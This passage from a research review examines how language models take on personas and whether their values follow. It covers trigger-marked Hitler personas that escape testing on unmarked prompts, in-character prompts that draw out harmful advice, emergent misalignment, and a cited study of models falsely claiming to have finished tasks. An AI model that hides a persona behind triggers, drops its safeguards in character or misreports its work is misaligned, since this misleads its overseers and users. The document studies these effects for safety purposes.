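Berczi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts for five passes, testing it after each one. They then tried to undo the effect with in-context examples of an ordinary assistant's replies, such as that it doesn't wear glasses because it has no physical form.

After the second pass, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the assistant examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After the fifth pass, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered only 14%. The earlier log-odds account gives a natural explanation for this drop. The odds on the persona were about 2.4 to 1 after the second pass and 99 to 1 after the fifth, roughly 40 times higher, so the same counter-evidence would leave the persona much more probable.

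In another experiment, a copy of the model was trained to identify as Hitler only when a pair of formatting markers surrounded the question. With the markers, it did so 60% of the time. Adding assistant examples with the markers reduced this to 0%, but adding examples without them raised it to 72%. The model seems to have learned that unmarked text comes from the assistant, so the unmarked examples only confirmed that rule.

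A prompt could create the same kind of switch without fine-tuning. When Llama's prompt contained equal numbers of marked Hitler facts and unmarked assistant answers, it identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time on marked questions and stayed closer to the assistant on unmarked ones. Swapping the markers reversed the result. A developer who tested such a model's values only on unmarked questions could miss the persona.

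### Is the model only playing a part?

A reader tried to repeat the first experiment by pasting 15 of the Hitler facts into a single message to Llama, followed by a question about gender roles, but got a different response. In one run, the reply included a comment that the user seemed to be assembling somebody's profile. In another, it included an inference that the person held traditional views, followed by a neutral answer. This made the reader more sceptical of the result, because the model might be following an implied instruction to play a character.

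Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and agreed that personas induced by in-context examples are "largely role-play". They still count this as a kind of persona selection, since many models also take on the character's typical behaviour. They added that fine-tuned personas seemed to go beyond role-play more often in their early experiments.

The objection affects what we can predict about a model's behavior. A model that is acting may stop when someone challenges it, and it may keep using its own knowledge while playing the role. But harmful output, such as bad advice from a model playing Hitler, is no safer because the model is acting.

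In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with outdated factual beliefs. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types from the same periods. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "luminiferous aether", and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

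The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They scaled its output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If a model playing Darwin had come to treat the aether as real, the score for the statement about it should move towards 1. They also had the model assert each false statement in character, then told it that many experts disagreed.

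In the identity test, Llama 3.3 70B claimed the right identity in 100% of answers with a detailed prompt and in 98% after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona. But the fine-tuning moved the outdated beliefs only 0.05 along the scale. When challenged, the fine-tuned models stood by these beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements that were accepted in the person's time and still are. They often withdrew the outdated claim while staying in character.

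| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Movement towards "true" | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trains a model to follow a written account of a character's outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. It made the models much more committed to the old beliefs. They also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

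The last row of the table comes from a model that became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, with no historical figure involved. Its scores are only roughly comparable because the researchers tested it on different claims. The 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible.

These results support the view that prompted personas are mostly performances, and suggest that ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers may produce little more than that. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might track how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. For the question of values, the larger limitation is that they tested facts. A claim such as "Loyalty matters more than honesty" has no agreed truth value for a probe to detect. A model playing Stalin could treat modern physics as true and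 still recommend what Stalin would have done.

### Claiming an identity and acting on it

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of tests that scores these two things separately. The first score, persona-adoption depth, measures identity adoption. It combines measures of how often the model presents itself as the persona, whether it admits to being an AI or playing a role, and whether it keeps up the identity when asked to step out of character.

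The second score is value drift. It combines six measures:

- how much less often the model refuses harmful requests
- how far it engages with those requests in character
- whether its refusals weaken over a nine-turn conversation
- how misaligned its answers are on two separate sets of questions about values
- whether it claims, in character, knowledge that the person could not have had, such as how to program in Python

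Both scores run from 0 to 1, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The main experiment covered two real people, Joseph Stalin and Marie Curie, and two fictional villains, Lord Voldemort and Darth Vader. GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 all received in-context facts and a system prompt, and the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 as Stalin and as Voldemort.

The most detailed results are for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort:

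| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Identity adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical facts in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with markers, markers present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt with an instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The model given in-context facts, the ordinary fine-tuned model and the model with the full system prompt all gave Voldemort's name when asked who they were. They responded very differently when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The model given facts refused, the fine-tuned model suggested finding something compromising in the journalists' past, and the model with the system prompt advised turning the public against them.

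The name-only row is the most relevant to someone who wants an expert's help. The prompt "You are Lord Voldemort" was enough for strong identity adoption, but it produced less than a third of the value drift seen with the full prompt. Most of the drift came with the instruction to answer in character, so a user who adds "answer as he would" may be unintentionally asking for the person's values.

On GPT-4.1, the results for Stalin were much like those for Voldemort. The system prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, though fine-tuning produced more drift on a few measures of values. In-context facts caused little drift. Curie was the control, and models could adopt her identity deeply with almost no drift. The results for Vader on Llama were in between, with strong adoption and moderate drift.

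In-context facts caused little drift, while the same team found a large fall in alignment for Hitler, possibly because the two tests measure different things. The drift score includes several measures of how a model handles plainly harmful requests, and safety training may protect refusals of those requests better than it protects opinions about ruling the world. GPT-4.1 had also resisted Hitler's values better than Llama had. Personascope did not include Hitler, so the results can't be compared directly.

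Claude adopted these personas far less than the other models did. With the full Voldemort prompt, its identity adoption was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. It mostly kept answering as the usual assistant, and seldom refused to answer questions about its identity. Berczi and colleagues think the likely cause is Anthropic's training of Claude's character.

Claude does accept some new names, though. In *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, a follow-up that used Personascope, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the identity of Kimi, a rival AI assistant, in all ten attempts. Switching to the name of a similar assistant may be easier than becoming Voldemort.

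### Can values change without the identity?

Across nearly 60 combinations of model, persona and method, Berczi and colleagues found none that combined a large drift in values with low adoption of the identity. This might suggest a safety check in which a developer asks the model who it is and investigates its values only if it gives the wrong name.

The evidence doesn't support relying on such a check. Nearly all the combinations were deliberate attempts to give a model a named persona, so they had little chance of including a model whose values had changed for some other reason. The medical-advice models in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues are a likely counterexample. Nobody had trained them to take on a name, but they gave misaligned answers to 6–13% of open-ended questions, depending on the model.

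Models also often took on a new identity but kept their old values. One test used a misaligned model from an earlier study, where such models had begun calling themselves Thor and talking about exposing threats to the AI community. Given a system prompt that waived ethical limits, the model called itself Thor every time but refused all 40 harmful requests.

### How sturdy are the scores?

Most Personascope results use only eight samples per question. If a model does something in four of eight samples, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 22% to 78%. The overall scores are steadier because they combine many questions, but comparisons on a single question are very uncertain. Berczi and colleagues repeated the four main Voldemort tests with 32 samples each and concluded that the results from the smaller samples were reasonably stable.

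The wording of the questions also made a large difference. When open questions replaced leading ones, one measure fell from 0.80 to zero. Another, which tracked whether Voldemort explained away gaps in his story, fell from 0.94 to 0.55. The researchers therefore used the open wording for all their main scores.

They also tried three rewordings of the full Voldemort prompt. Across all four versions, identity adoption stayed between 0.91 and 0.99 and value drift between 0.56 and 0.66. Using Claude as the judge lowered the drift score for the original prompt only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.58. These checks make the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort more credible, but there were no equivalent checks for Stalin or Curie.

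One reader doubted that a short prompt could change a model as deeply as fine-tuning, citing research in which fine-tuned characters held up much better against adversarial prompts. The reader also wondered whether larger models are simply better at following system prompts. The study by Sturgeon and colleagues partly supports the doubt about prompting. Its prompted and fine-tuned personas claimed an identity about equally well, but a judge rated the fine-tuned ones far more in character on open questions, at 87 out of 100 compared with 59. Which method appears to go deeper may therefore depend on whether the test measures claimed identity or outlook.

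The length of a conversation also matters. With its full prompt, the Voldemort persona refused to help with dangerous chemistry on the third turn but gave advice on suppressing the press by the ninth. Berczi and colleagues interpret this as the model's moral limits eroding, though the second request may simply have been easier to accept. By contrast, *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models in long dialogues and found that they gradually returned to their default behaviour. A brief test could therefore miss a persona's worst conduct or exaggerate how long its influence lasts.

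### Changes that are not obviously harmful

Five of the six parts of the value drift score measure refusals or alignment, so the score mainly detects movement towards harm. Berczi and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that Curie scores near zero because her persona is cooperative. If her name made a model put scientific discovery ahead of profit, or encouraged it to take more risks with its own safety, the model's values would have changed, but the score would barely register it.

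Hiring decisions are one way to look for such changes. For each of 332,044 jobs advertised in India, *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) had Llama-3.1-8B choose whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who had the same qualifications, should get an interview. It then asked the model to make recommendations from the perspectives of 99 influential people of the past thousand years.

By default, the model chose the woman in 41% of the cases where it made a choice. This rose to 99% when the model was given the identity of Mary Wollstonecraft, an early advocate of women's rights, and to 94–95% with Margaret Sanger, Eleanor Roosevelt, Susan B. Anthony and Elizabeth Stanton. These choices fit the five women's public views, and an ordinary test of harmful requests would not have detected them.

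However, all but four of the 99 names raised the share of women, so some of the effect must come from naming any famous person, or from asking for a perspective. The largest increases came from naming campaigners for women's rights, which is the strongest evidence that individual values matter.

The results for Curie are less favorable. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted the cutoff so that the model chose women for exactly half of the jobs, then examined which jobs those were. About 25% of the women would have had to change occupation to match the men's distribution with the default prompt, compared with 32–33% with Curie. The jobs given to women also paid less, by about 9% with the default prompt and at least 35% with Curie.

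The Curie persona looked harmless in Personascope but made a different model's hiring more stereotyped. The model may associate famous inventors and artists with traditional ideas about who does which job. Curie's own views are probably not the reason, because the pay gap was similarly large for the Wright brothers and Charlie Chaplin, and Albert Einstein and Pablo Picasso produced about the same separation of occupations.

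Refusals complicate the comparison for more notorious figures. The model refused to choose in 99% of cases as Hitler and 57% as Stalin, compared with 6% by default. When it did choose as Stalin, it separated men and women by occupation very little. But these choices exclude the cases it refused, so they are poor evidence that the model had adopted communist ideas about women's work.

Experiments of this kind need several comparison names to show whether an effect is specific to one identity. The follow-up to Personascope, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, tested an open model, GLM 5.2, in scenarios that rewarded lying, such as falsely telling an employer that it had finished a task. The model lied in 63–69% of cases with no system prompt, 22% when told "you are Claude", 20–40% when given other assistant identities, and 43% when the prompt contained only the date. About half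 of the improvement under Claude's name therefore came from having any system prompt, and that name had no clear advantage over the others.

### Does ambition come along too?

No public experiment appears to measure ambition or power-seeking under a real person's name. The closest studies test either a personality type or how models respond to ambitious users.

Weber and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questionnaires about manipulation and other self-serving traits. On one test, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 averaged 1.87 by default and 4.38 when told to have an antagonistic personality. GPT-3.5 rose from 1.62 to 2.82. So a model can describe itself as ruthless when asked. But these roles were invented, and a questionnaire doesn't show what a model would do with real authority. Personascope also included a questionnaire on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but left the answers out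 of its value drift score.

*PowerBench* (2026) deals with power more directly, measuring how much a model helps a user who is trying to gain power and whether this depends on who the user is. It does not measure the model's own power-seeking. Other researchers have built text-based games that do, by tracking an AI agent's choices as the story unfolds.

Such games would test imported ambition better than questionnaires. In the war game described earlier, GPT-4o could answer questions like a strategist but mostly didn't make decisions like one. If it claimed to be ambitious, its decisions might not show that either. An experimenter could have the same model run a simulated company under the names of an empire-building founder, an equally famous person known for modesty, and an unknown manager, then under no name, and count how often it took more money or control than the task required. The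 count would include legal and profitable moves, such as forcing out a partner, which a model would have no reason to refuse and a test for harmful answers would probably miss.

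## Does the model reproduce the person or a public image?

If a model ran a simulated company more aggressively under a famous founder's name, it might be reproducing the founder's real ambitions, or it might be reproducing what journalists, rivals and screenwriters have said about the founder.

A model learns about public figures from what they published and from what other people wrote about them. Both leave out most of a person's private reasoning. An investor's letters explain why they invested in some companies, but rarely why they rejected hundreds of others. Other people's accounts favour whatever makes a good story. The earlier experiment on Alex, the invented character, suggests that stories about someone can shape how a model speaks as them.

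To find out which version a model reproduces, researchers need a record of the person that doesn't depend on reputation. They can use a politician's voting record, or ask an ordinary person the same questions they ask the simulation.

### Simulated lawmakers

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) tested three small chatbots on 552 politicians, the members of the 116th US Congress and the president. They asked each model for a statement by a named politician and began the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They then trained probes on the model's activations at that point to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology that political scientists calculate from lawmakers' votes.

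For each model, the averaged predictions of the 32 best probes ranked politicians from liberal to conservative. For politicians left out of the probes' training, this ranking correlated with the real one at 0.86 to 0.89.

Much of this result could come from party membership alone. Suppose the two parties are the same size and every Republican votes to the right of every Democrat, which is close to the truth for that Congress. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would still score 0.75. Under the same assumptions, a score of 0.87 implies a correlation of only about 0.5 within each party. So the models represented each politician's party very well and their position within it moderately well.

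The models might also have memorised the scores, which are public. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that asked for text from 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with ratings of the outlets' political slant at 0.72 to 0.80, so the probes had found a general left–right direction.

However, the prompt ended before the model wrote any of the statement, and the researchers did not compare finished statements with the politicians' real ones. A model could place a senator correctly and still write a speech the senator would never give.

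In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. She then pushed the model's activations along that direction while it completed 150 prompts. How partisan the completions sound depends partly on how hard she pushed. She did not compare them with what real politicians say, so the study did not test whether simulated partisans are more extreme than real ones, as the title suggests it would.

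Tam's most relevant finding is that the model invented quotations. When pushed to the right, it completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning about a "massive tax increase" from Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. When pushed to the left on expanding the Supreme Court, it attributed to Barack Obama a statement calling the idea a "grave threat" to democracy. Tam could find no source for either quotation, though the model got the speakers' general politics right. Someone who asks a model for a named expert's opinion could similarly get a view that merely suits the expert's political or intellectual camp.

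### Simulations of ordinary people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test on people who could check the answers. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then put each transcript into a prompt, told GPT-4o to imitate that person, and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of backgrounds and attitudes.

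GPT-4o gave the person's exact answer 68.85% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the source of the claim that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. But GPT-4o already scored 0.71 on this scale when it had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, so the interview added 0.14.

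People's own consistency is the right ceiling because their answers vary with mood and attention even when their views don't change. Suppose a woman answers "agree" to a question 90% of the time and "disagree" otherwise. Two of her answers will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect copy of her would also match her 82% of the time, so the other 18% shouldn't be counted as errors. A model that always predicted "agree" would match her 90% of the time, but only because it would be more consistent than she is.

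A larger test on new questions was much less encouraging. It used *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other subjects. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a "digital twin" of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and had the twins answer the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a particular article and attitudes towards hiring algorithms.

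| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (GPT-4.1's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale, so its accuracy is 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

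The full set of answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, which was not statistically significant, but it improved the correlation more. In an example Peng and colleagues use to explain how this can happen, two demographically similar people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on the full data might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second preserves the order of the two people's ratings.

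### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The headline figures measure different things. The 85% is a ratio of exact matches, and the 0.20 compares people with one another on a single question. The raw accuracy scores are also on different scales, since random answers would score 27% in the first study and 63% in the second.

Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose Ann rates the importance of family, work and horoscopes at 7, 5 and 1, and Ben rates them at 6, 4 and 2. A generic simulation that answers 7, 5 and 2 for everybody has a correlation above 0.99 with each of them, because almost everyone cares more about family than about horoscopes. But its answers don't show that Ann cares more about work than Ben does. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two kinds of correlation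 separately.

The studies also differed in how closely the test questions resembled what the model had read about the person. The first study's researchers later estimated that the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues deliberately used many new questions. Their twins showed a strong bias towards default options in a classic published experiment but not in a new experiment on the same bias, so they may have been repeating the published result. The test with new questions is the better guide for a user who wants to know what an expert would do in an unfamiliar situation.

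Some of the shortfall comes from the personal data rather than the model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on the same data, plus up to 650 other participants' real answers to the question it was tested on. Its predictions still had a correlation below 0.29 with people's answers. So 500 answers about someone may not contain enough information to predict that person's response to something new. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1 did not help much either.

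### What a fuller description improves

Park and colleagues later revised their study, using Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the same people. They also tested for several of the distortions Peng's team had found.

| Measure | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's survey answers | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
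| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Average error in games for real money (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The figures for real people in the first and last rows come from the retest two weeks later. On survey answers, the fuller description closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency. It also made the simulations more individual. The demographic simulation agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. The simulation based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the simulation of nobody in particular 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

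The third row comes closest to showing whether simulated partisans are exaggerated. Real people's opinions fit their ideology only loosely, so a conservative may hold liberal views on several subjects. The simulated people's opinions were much easier to predict from their ideology, even when the model had a two-hour interview to draw on. As a group, they leaned hardly any further left or right than the real participants, so the distortion was mainly in how consistent their opinions were.

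The last row matters most for goals. In five games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, a fuller description did not improve the predictions. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, about the same as the simulations' error. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. A famous person's memoirs and speeches probably have the same weakness.

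Three of the study's authors are founders of Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, though they designed the study and did the first analyses before founding the company. One of them, Michael Bernstein, told Scientific American in *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person, although it seems to be enough for a sense of someone's attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that matching questionnaire answers is a narrow test that doesn't show whether a close friend would accept the simulation as the person, or whether the likeness would last.

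### Personas fade during long conversations

The likeness may not last even within one conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, and drifted back to their default behaviour. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten different points and added test questions there.

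As the dialogues went on, the models sounded less like their characters and reflected the characters' backgrounds less well. Their answers to a personality test moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no persona. Their refusals of harmful requests also became more like that model's. The models lost more of the character when users asked for help with tasks. Every dialogue fitted within the model's context window, so the models still had the original instruction.

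The mixture formula suggests that each recipe written in the assistant's usual manner is further evidence that the assistant is the author, which makes the next reply more assistant-like. If so, a user who works through a long problem with "Marie Curie" may be talking mostly to the default assistant by the end. The change might also be harder to notice than with HAL 9000, because a scientist has fewer catchphrases that could disappear.

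The default model strongly influences simulations of ordinary people from the start. The digital twins' answers were closer to those of GPT-4.1 with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

### Would a fuller life story or more training help?

Kang (2026) argues in the dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models* that much of this failure comes from asking an assistant to play a role. Base models learn from hundreds of millions of writers, and post-training suppresses much of that variety. Kang has a base model answer an open question such as "Tell me about yourself" with a first-person life story. Kang then selects stories whose narrators match the demographics of a survey's respondents and puts each story before the survey questions.

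With these life stories, base models matched the spread of opinion in Pew Research Center surveys more closely than with earlier persona prompts. Kang also tested whether a simulated partisan answers as a real member of the party would or as outsiders imagine they would. Real partisans tend to overestimate how prejudiced the other side is against them, and the simulated partisans made the same mistake. Longer and more consistent life stories worked better.

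This is good evidence that the model isn't just reproducing crude stereotypes of groups, but the life stories belonged to invented people and the comparisons were with whole populations. A set of simulations can have the right mix of opinions without any one of them matching a particular person. There is also some evidence that extra detail has diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, the accuracy of the simulations based on interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But they used an assistant model, and a base model might make more use of the detail.

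*Guardian Angels* (2026), an essay by Gwern, argues that prompting will never be enough, because even a very long prompt mostly selects from what a model has already learned. Gwern reports that GPT-3 seemed to understand "Gwern" better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although Gwern had published millions more words for the newer model to learn from. This is one writer's impression, but it fits the weak results of prompted imitation in earlier sections.

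Gwern proposes that a personal model should keep training on its user's documents and ask the user about cases where it is uncertain. Each correction would change the model's weights so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. The proposal borrows from DAgger, a training method in which an expert corrects a learner in situations that result from the learner's own actions. Such corrections could show how someone judges cases they have never written about, which the public record does not.

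The revised study by Park and colleagues gives this idea some indirect support. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on participants' own responses, which removed a median of 69% of the distortion across eight measures compared with simulation from demographics. Prompting Claude with the interview and survey answers removed 53.5%. But they trained one model on many people's answers and did not ask anyone for corrections.

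Gwern has founded a startup to build these personal models, so the essay partly promotes his business. The method also needs the cooperation of the person being modeled, so it can't reproduce someone who has died, such as Marie Curie. A model that learns from corrections learns what its user approves of, which may differ from what the user does. For example, a manager may correct the model for taking credit for other people's work but still do it at the office.

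### How a model could get someone's ambitions wrong

The same problems could make a model overstate or understate a famous person's ambition. Suppose a founder takes extra control in 20% of the decisions that allow it. The founder's own writing might suggest 5%, while books and films about the founder might suggest 60%. A model that gave both equal weight would take control 32.5% of the time, more often than the founder does. If it gave the founder's own writing 90% of the weight, it would do so 10.5% of the time, less often than the founder does.

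Some simulations of ordinary people are more generous or trusting than the people themselves, and others are more self-interested. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were more trusting than the people they represented, and more willing to pay taxes to improve everyone's healthcare. In the money games run by Park and colleagues, the prompted simulations leaned too far towards the choices that earned the most, while the fine-tuned model was too generous. Both drew on the same participants' interviews and survey answers, yet neither reproduced how those people treated money. Different base models may explain part of the contrast between them.

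If a model imitating a founder is less ambitious than the founder, that might be an improvement when the model is running a company, but it would be a mistake when a competitor is using the model to predict what the founder will do.

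## Can a model take the skill and leave the values?

A company might want a model to have a founder's judgement without the founder's desire for control. There are two broad hypotheses about whether a model can separate the two.

The bundle hypothesis holds that drawing on one part of a persona brings in the rest. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defines personas in a similar way, as stable profiles that we can interpret as characters with "broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits". The persona selection model is also closer to this view, since it explains why a model trained to write insecure code might become hostile in general. The separate-features hypothesis holds that a model represents skill, style, claimed identity and values in partly separate ways, and that a developer could change one without changing the others.

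Ordinary prompting can't easily distinguish the hypotheses, because separate traits can still be correlated. Suppose half the founders in the training data are skilled, and 60% of the skilled ones and 20% of the unskilled ones are ruthless, so 40% are ruthless overall. A prompt that establishes only that the founder is skilled raises the chance of ruthlessness to 60%, even if the model represents the two traits separately.

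The hypotheses predict different results when the prompt also asks for a founder who isn't ruthless. If the features are separate, the model can write as one of the 40% of skilled founders who fit the description, without losing any skill. If a persona is a bundle, the model has to switch to a different character and may lose some of the skill. The most useful experiments therefore change one part of a persona and measure whether the other parts change too.

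### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model has moved from its default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found it in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five prompts for each. Every model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt. The researchers discarded answers in which the model did not play the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

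They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, depending on the model. The first direction was very similar in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the professional extreme of this direction, but well inside the range of roles on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for all the roles that the model fully played. This axis points almost the same way as the first direction.

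Several expert roles that users ask for, such as analyst, researcher and tutor, lie near the Assistant. This fits the weak effect of expert job titles on accuracy, since asking for an analyst barely moves the model from where it starts. The models usually still described themselves as AI in such roles. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from the Assistant while it played an economist, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. These roles were all general types, so the study doesn't show where a named economist would lie.

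Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts bad behaviour. They had a model answer an unrelated question in some role, then sent it a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied (correlation between 0.39 and 0.52). But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful replies. Moving away from the Assistant makes other values possible, and the role determines which ones appear. This result is consistent with both hypotheses, because the angel and the demon might each be a bundle.

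### Keeping a model close to its default

If harmful values appear when a model moves away from the Assistant, a developer could limit the movement. Lu and colleagues did this with a method called activation capping, which changes the activations at a layer as follows:

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis, *h*·*v* is how far the activations extend along the axis, and *τ* is the lowest value allowed for *h*·*v*. If *τ* is 10 and the activations extend only 4 units towards the Assistant, the formula adds the missing 6, but if they extend 14, it changes nothing. The researchers set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the values observed across default and in-role answers. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

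Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to obtain them. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. With capping, Qwen still took on the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

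The experiment is better evidence that developers can block a persona's values than that they can keep its expertise. The models kept the role and mostly lost its harmful values, but the four tests measured abilities that the models have by default, not skill that a persona had added. If naming Kasparov did improve a model's chess, holding the model near the Assistant might remove that improvement too.

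### Character, style and behaviour inside a model

Other work on activations treats a persona as a sum of parts. *PERSONA* (2026) represents personality traits as separate vectors and predicts how much of each to add for a given prompt. It predicted amounts near zero for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Answering such questions apparently requires little adjustment of personality, which gives some support to the idea that knowledge and personality are separate features, although MMLU doesn't test any particular person's expertise. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly describe the Assistant as a configuration of traits that formed during pretraining, but leave open how trait directions combine when several are present.

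Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the separation more directly and found evidence for both hypotheses. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. The differences in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, shared a small set of directions. About 82% of this shared set lay outside a comparable set for writing style, which suggests that this model, at least, represents who is speaking mostly separately from how they sound.

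Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful data, after which 27.7% of its answers were broadly misaligned. Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

But removing the directions, which blocked the change in values, also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour demonstrated in the training data, as the bundle hypothesis predicts. However, that behaviour was itself harmful, and giving bad advice may depend on bad values in a way that playing good chess does not. Repeating the experiment with a harmless skill would be much more informative, as would using more than one model.

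Even if personas are bundles of traits, the traits in some of them may be only loosely connected. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a persona induced by fine-tuning will be, or whether that persona can fully explain the fine-tuned model's behavior.

### Which text does a persona accept as its own?

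Another way to study how a persona's parts fit together is to look at what it claims to have written. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) used 22 personas on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. Each persona wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The model then reread each summary under every persona, and as the plain Assistant, and judged each time whether it had written it.

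On average, personas gave a 78% probability that their own summaries were theirs, and no persona's summaries got a higher probability from another persona than from itself. The personas split into two groups. Those close to the Assistant, such as the librarian and the professor, tended to accept one another's text as their own, and so did distinctive ones, such as the poet and the wizard. Personas rarely accepted text from the other group. Acceptance wasn't always mutual. The pirate gave the dragon's summaries a 97% probability of being its own, but the dragon gave the pirate's only 30%.

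G. found that the Assistant serves as a fixed point of comparison. For distinctive personas, the best predictor of acceptance was this difference:

uncertainty when reading as the Assistant − uncertainty when reading as the persona

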